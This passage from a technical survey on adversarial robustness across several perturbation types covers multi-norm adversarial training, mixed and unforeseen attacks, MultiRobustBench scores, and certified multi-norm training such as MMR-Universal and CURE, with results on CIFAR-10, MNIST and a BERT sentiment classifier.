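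On CIFAR-10, the max network for ℓ∞ and ℓ1 lost little clean accuracy. It had 91.2%, compared with 90.8% and 92.0% for the two networks trained on one family each. Its accuracy was 65.7% under ℓ∞ attacks and 62.5% under ℓ1 attacks, and only a few percent of images resisted one family and not the other. Its accuracy on the training images reached 100%, which suggests that poor generalisation, and not only a conflict between the families, limits its robustness.

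Both strategies run a separate attack for every family, so the computation they need grows with the number of families. Multi steepest descent, by Maini, Wong and Kolter, instead runs one search over all the norms. At every step it tries a move in each norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most.

*Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) describes two further approaches. Croce and Hein (2022) showed that briefly fine-tuning a published network can make it robust to several norms, with far less computation than training from scratch. RAMP, Jiang and Singh's earlier method, concentrates on the pair of norms that conflict most, because improving robustness in one norm may reduce robustness in a second much more than improving the second reduces the first. It also keeps the parts of ordinary training updates that align with the adversarial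 updates.

### Attacks that mix two families

Union accuracy covers only attackers who use one family per image. Tramèr and Boneh also tested networks trained with the max strategy against attackers who divide their budget between families, for example by making half the permitted rotation and adding half the permitted noise.

| Dataset and families | One family per image | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST: ℓ∞ and movements | 83.8% | 62.6% |
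| CIFAR-10: ℓ∞ and movements | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10: ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |

Mixing perturbations from two norms helps the attacker only a little. For a linear classifier it doesn't help at all, because each attack lowers the score in proportion to the budget it uses. Splitting the budget between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 therefore lowers the score by a weighted average of what the two attacks would achieve separately, which can't exceed the larger of them.

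Halving the number of rotations and shifts an attacker can choose from usually reduces the damage by much less than half, and the attacker can use the rest of the perturbation budget to add noise. A network with good union accuracy, meaning that it resists each type of perturbation on its own, may therefore still fail when a picture is both slightly rotated and noisy.

### Preparing for unforeseen attacks

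Multi-family training requires choosing the perturbation families in advance, and an attacker may use a different one. Perceptual adversarial training, by Laidlaw and colleagues, instead lets the training attack make any change that keeps the image close to the original under a distance called LPIPS. LPIPS compares a neural network's internal responses to two images, and it matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel norms do.

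The resulting networks resist several attacks that were not used in training. But Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, point out that the LPIPS set contains a large share of the perturbations used in those tests. Some of the apparent transfer may therefore come from training on a broader set.

Under a stricter proposed definition, an attack is unforeseen only if its perturbation set T strictly contains the set S used in training. For example, to study how a network trained against ℓ∞ noise handles rotations, one would test it on a set that contains both. The question is then how much the worst-case loss can grow when the set expands from S to T.

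Their answer splits the network into a feature extractor h and a final classifier. The variation of h over a perturbation set is the largest distance between the features of any two images in the set, averaged over the data:

V(h, T) = E [ max over x₁, x₂ in T(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

If the final classifier has a Lipschitz constant of at most σ and the loss function has a Lipschitz constant of at most ρ, the average worst-case loss is at most ρ · σ · V(h, T) higher over T than over S. For example, if ρ = 1, σ = 2 and the variation V(h, T) is 0.3, the difference is at most 0.6.

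The defender doesn't know T and can measure the variation only over S, so the argument also needs an expansion function, which bounds the variation over T in terms of the variation over S. Such a function doesn't always exist. For example, S might let an attacker change only the first pixel, while T also allows changes to the second. A feature extractor that ignores the first pixel has zero variation over S, but its output may change greatly when the second pixel changes. Low variation over S is useful evidence of low variation over T only if the unforeseen changes affect the features in a related way.

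Variation regularisation adds the variation over S to the training loss. Dai and colleagues report that it improved robustness to unforeseen attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet. Combining it with perceptual training raised accuracy under LPIPS attacks by 21% and achieved the best result at the time against a union of ℓ∞ noise, ℓ2 noise, spatial distortion and recolouring.

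A broader test gave less favourable results. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) evaluated 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks against nine attack types, each at 20 strengths. Three of the attacks use different norms, and the other six are recolouring, LPIPS, two JPEG attacks and two spatial distortions, one of them elastic. The elastic and JPEG attacks come from a paper by Kang and colleagues on unforeseen adversaries, which also introduced attacks that add artificial snow and fog.

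The benchmark divides a network's accuracy under each attack by the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on that attack, then multiplies by 100. A network with 30% accuracy scores 50 if the ResNet-18 has 60%. This makes results easier to compare across attacks of different difficulty, but the scores aren't accuracies.

The best average score was 67.76, for a network trained on ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks with extra data. Without the extra data, the same method scored 63.54. A network trained only against ℓ2 attacks, with a million synthetic images, scored 65.44. So adding images can raise the average score about as much as training against attacks in more norms.

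Every defence failed almost completely on at least one of the 180 attacks. The highest score any network got on its worst attack was 3.30, from perceptual training with variation regularisation. A classifier that always gave the same answer would score at least 10, because no attack could lower its accuracy below 10%.

Spatial distortions were the hardest to resist. No network averaged more than 38.48 on the elastic attacks or 50.35 on the other spatial attack. The norm scores may be too high for networks with masked gradients, because the benchmark leaves out the gradient-free Square Attack to save time.

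Some methods that improve robustness within one norm didn't consistently improve it across different types of attack. With perceptual training, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally scored higher than the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. Longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst score, mainly because of elastic attacks. Adding a million synthetic images raised the average considerably but left the worst score about the same.

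### Are certified networks equally specialised?

A certificate in one norm implies only a small radius in another, but a verifier can test the network directly in the second norm. Jiang and colleagues did this for networks trained with SABR, which propagates a small box around an attacked image. The networks were trained against ℓ∞ changes only, and the researchers then used α,β-CROWN to try to certify them in three norms.

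| Dataset | Radii: ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1 | Clean | Certified, ℓ∞ | Certified, ℓ2 | Certified, ℓ1 | Certified, union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1, 0.5, 1 | 99.2% | 97.0% | 96.5% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| MNIST | 0.3, 1, 2 | 98.7% | 92.1% | 69.6% | 38.9% | 38.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255, 0.25, 0.5 | 79.2% | 60.3% | 67.3% | 75.9% | 60.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255, 0.5, 1 | 51.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
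| CIFAR-100 | 2/255, 0.25, 0.5 | 39.7% | 26.4% | 16.0% | 18.6% | 14.8% |

The degree of specialisation depends strongly on the radii. On CIFAR-10 at the smaller radii, every image certified in ℓ∞ was also certified in the other two norms, so the network's certified accuracy on the union was the same as in ℓ∞. At the larger radii, its certified accuracy on the union was about nine tenths lower than in ℓ∞.

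On CIFAR-10, the network trained only for ℓ2 showed the opposite pattern, with 56.5% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 but 0% at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

The certified accuracies show that provable robustness transfers poorly at the larger CIFAR-10 radii, but they don't measure how much actual robustness is missing. The ℓ∞-trained network classifies roughly 46% of the images correctly but without an ℓ2 certificate, and it may still be robust on some of them.

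Certified robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations transfers partly to small rotations and shears. The CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255 had 27.8% certified accuracy for rotations of up to 10 degrees, and 33.2% for rotations of up to 2 degrees combined with slight shearing. Against patch attacks that can rewrite any 2 × 2 square, ℓ∞-trained networks had 68.9% certified accuracy on MNIST and 0% on CIFAR-10.

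Jiang and colleagues tested three CIFAR-10 networks with certified training for geometric changes against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 perturbations. At an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, certified accuracy was 1.6% for the network trained on rotations alone, and 32.2% and 33.2% for the two trained on combinations of changes. The ℓ2 and ℓ1 results are harder to trust because the paper lists identical figures for all three networks.

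For text, they trained a BERT language model to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using certified losses on its internal vectors. They tested it with attacks instead of certifying it, since they consider full certification of such models infeasible at present. With ℓ∞ training alone, the model was 16.8% accurate under one word-substitution attack and 9.4% under another. Training for both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 raised these figures to 28.4% and 17.6%.

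### A certificate for every norm

*Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (Croce and Hein, 2019) shows that guarantees in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms can give useful guarantees in all the norms between them. For example, a linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and a score of 1 is robust to ℓ∞ changes smaller than 1/7 and to ℓ1 changes smaller than 1/4. Together, these two guarantees imply that it is also robust to ℓ2 changes smaller than 1/5.

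The ℓ∞ ball is a square, and the ℓ1 ball is a diamond whose corners stick out beyond the square's sides. The largest ℓ2 ball that fits inside their union has a radius of about 0.179. But a linear classifier's boundary is a straight line, so if it doesn't cut the square or the diamond, it can't cut the space between their corners either. A guarantee for both shapes therefore also covers their convex hull, the shape a rubber band would form if stretched around them.

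An ℓ2 ball of radius 0.2 fits inside this hull, and 0.2 is also the distance to the boundary. If x and y are the amounts by which the attacker lowers the two numbers, the boundary is the line 3x + 4y = 1, which contains the hull's edge from (1/7, 1/7) to (0, 1/4).

Croce and Hein derive the largest ℓp radius inside the hull for any number of dimensions. With ℓ1 radius ε₁ and ℓ∞ radius ε∞, it is

ε₁ / (ε₁/ε∞ − a + a^q)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

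and a is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞. When that ratio is a whole number, the ℓ2 radius is simply √(ε₁ · ε∞). For a CIFAR-10 image with ε₁ = 3 and ε∞ = 0.03, this gives 0.3, while the union of the two balls contains an ℓ2 ball of radius only 0.061. The radius from the hull doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, but the one from the union shrinks as the dimension grows.

Around an image, a ReLU network is linear only in the region where no ReLU switches on or off, so the certificate applies the hull argument inside that region. The distances to the region's edge and to the decision boundary therefore both limit the certified radii. Croce and Hein's training method, MMR-Universal, increases these distances by adding a penalty whenever a region edge or decision boundary is closer than a target distance in ℓ1 or ℓ∞. They report the first networks with non-trivial guarantees in ℓ1, ℓ2 and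 ℓ∞ together, on four datasets.

In Croce and Hein's experiments on ordinarily trained networks, none of the adversarial examples found in the ℓ1 ball was also in the ℓ∞ ball, or the reverse, at the radii they used. On MNIST, Jiang and colleagues found that all the ℓ∞ adversarial examples and 99% of the ℓ2 ones lay outside the other ball. A guarantee for the union of two such balls is therefore much stronger than a guarantee for either ball alone.

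### Certified training for several norms

Jiang and colleagues' framework, CURE, trains a general ReLU network on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations, and a separate verifier handles the proof. Three of its versions resemble multi-norm adversarial training. CURE-Joint averages the certified losses for the two norms, CURE-Max uses the larger loss, and CURE-Random applies each norm to half of every batch.

CURE-Scratch starts from the max version and adds two techniques. Bound alignment penalises differences between the score bounds in the two norms on images that the network can already certify in one norm. This encourages the network to become provable in both norms on those images. Gradient projection compares, layer by layer, the weight changes from certified training with those from ordinary training, and adds part of the ordinary change where the two point in similar directions. CURE-Finetune applies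 bound alignment to an existing ℓ∞-trained network.

The table gives results for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at the larger radii.

| Training | Clean | Certified, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Certified, ℓ2 0.5 | Certified, ℓ1 1 | Certified, union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 51.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| CURE-Joint | 51.3% | 23.9% | 34.0% | 38.6% | 21.4% |
| CURE-Max | 51.5% | 33.9% | 19.5% | 21.6% | 16.8% |
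| CURE-Random | 53.0% | 28.9% | 28.0% | 34.6% | 24.0% |
| CURE-Scratch | 49.5% | 34.2% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 26.3% |
| CURE-Finetune | 40.2% | 30.2% | 30.8% | 34.8% | 29.3% |

CURE-Scratch raises union accuracy by almost 23 points and lowers clean accuracy and ℓ∞ certified accuracy by about two points each. CURE-Finetune raises union accuracy by another three points but lowers clean accuracy by more than nine. Every version improves ℓ1 robustness, although none was trained on ℓ1 perturbations. Adding bound alignment to CURE-Max contributes 6.8 points of CURE-Scratch's union accuracy, and gradient projection contributes another 2.7.

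There is much less to gain where specialisation was mild. At the smaller CIFAR-10 radii, CURE-Scratch raised union accuracy from 60.3% to 61.2% and lowered clean accuracy from 79.2% to 76.0%. With 1,000 test images, a gain of 0.9 points could easily be due to chance. On TinyImageNet, the best version, CURE-Random, raised union accuracy from 12.9% to 23.5%, but that test used only 170 images.

Training for two norms also improved robustness to some perturbations outside both, though unevenly. On CIFAR-10, average certified accuracy over three sets of geometric changes rose from 28.1% with ℓ∞ training to 32.9% with CURE-Scratch and 34.9% with CURE-Joint. On MNIST, CURE-Scratch raised the average only from 63.4% to 64.0%. Against 2 × 2 patches on CIFAR-10, CURE-Random reached 16.0% and CURE-Scratch 10.1%, while CURE-Joint and CURE-Max stayed below 1%. All four methods trained on the same two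 norms, so the choice of norms alone can't explain the protection against patches.
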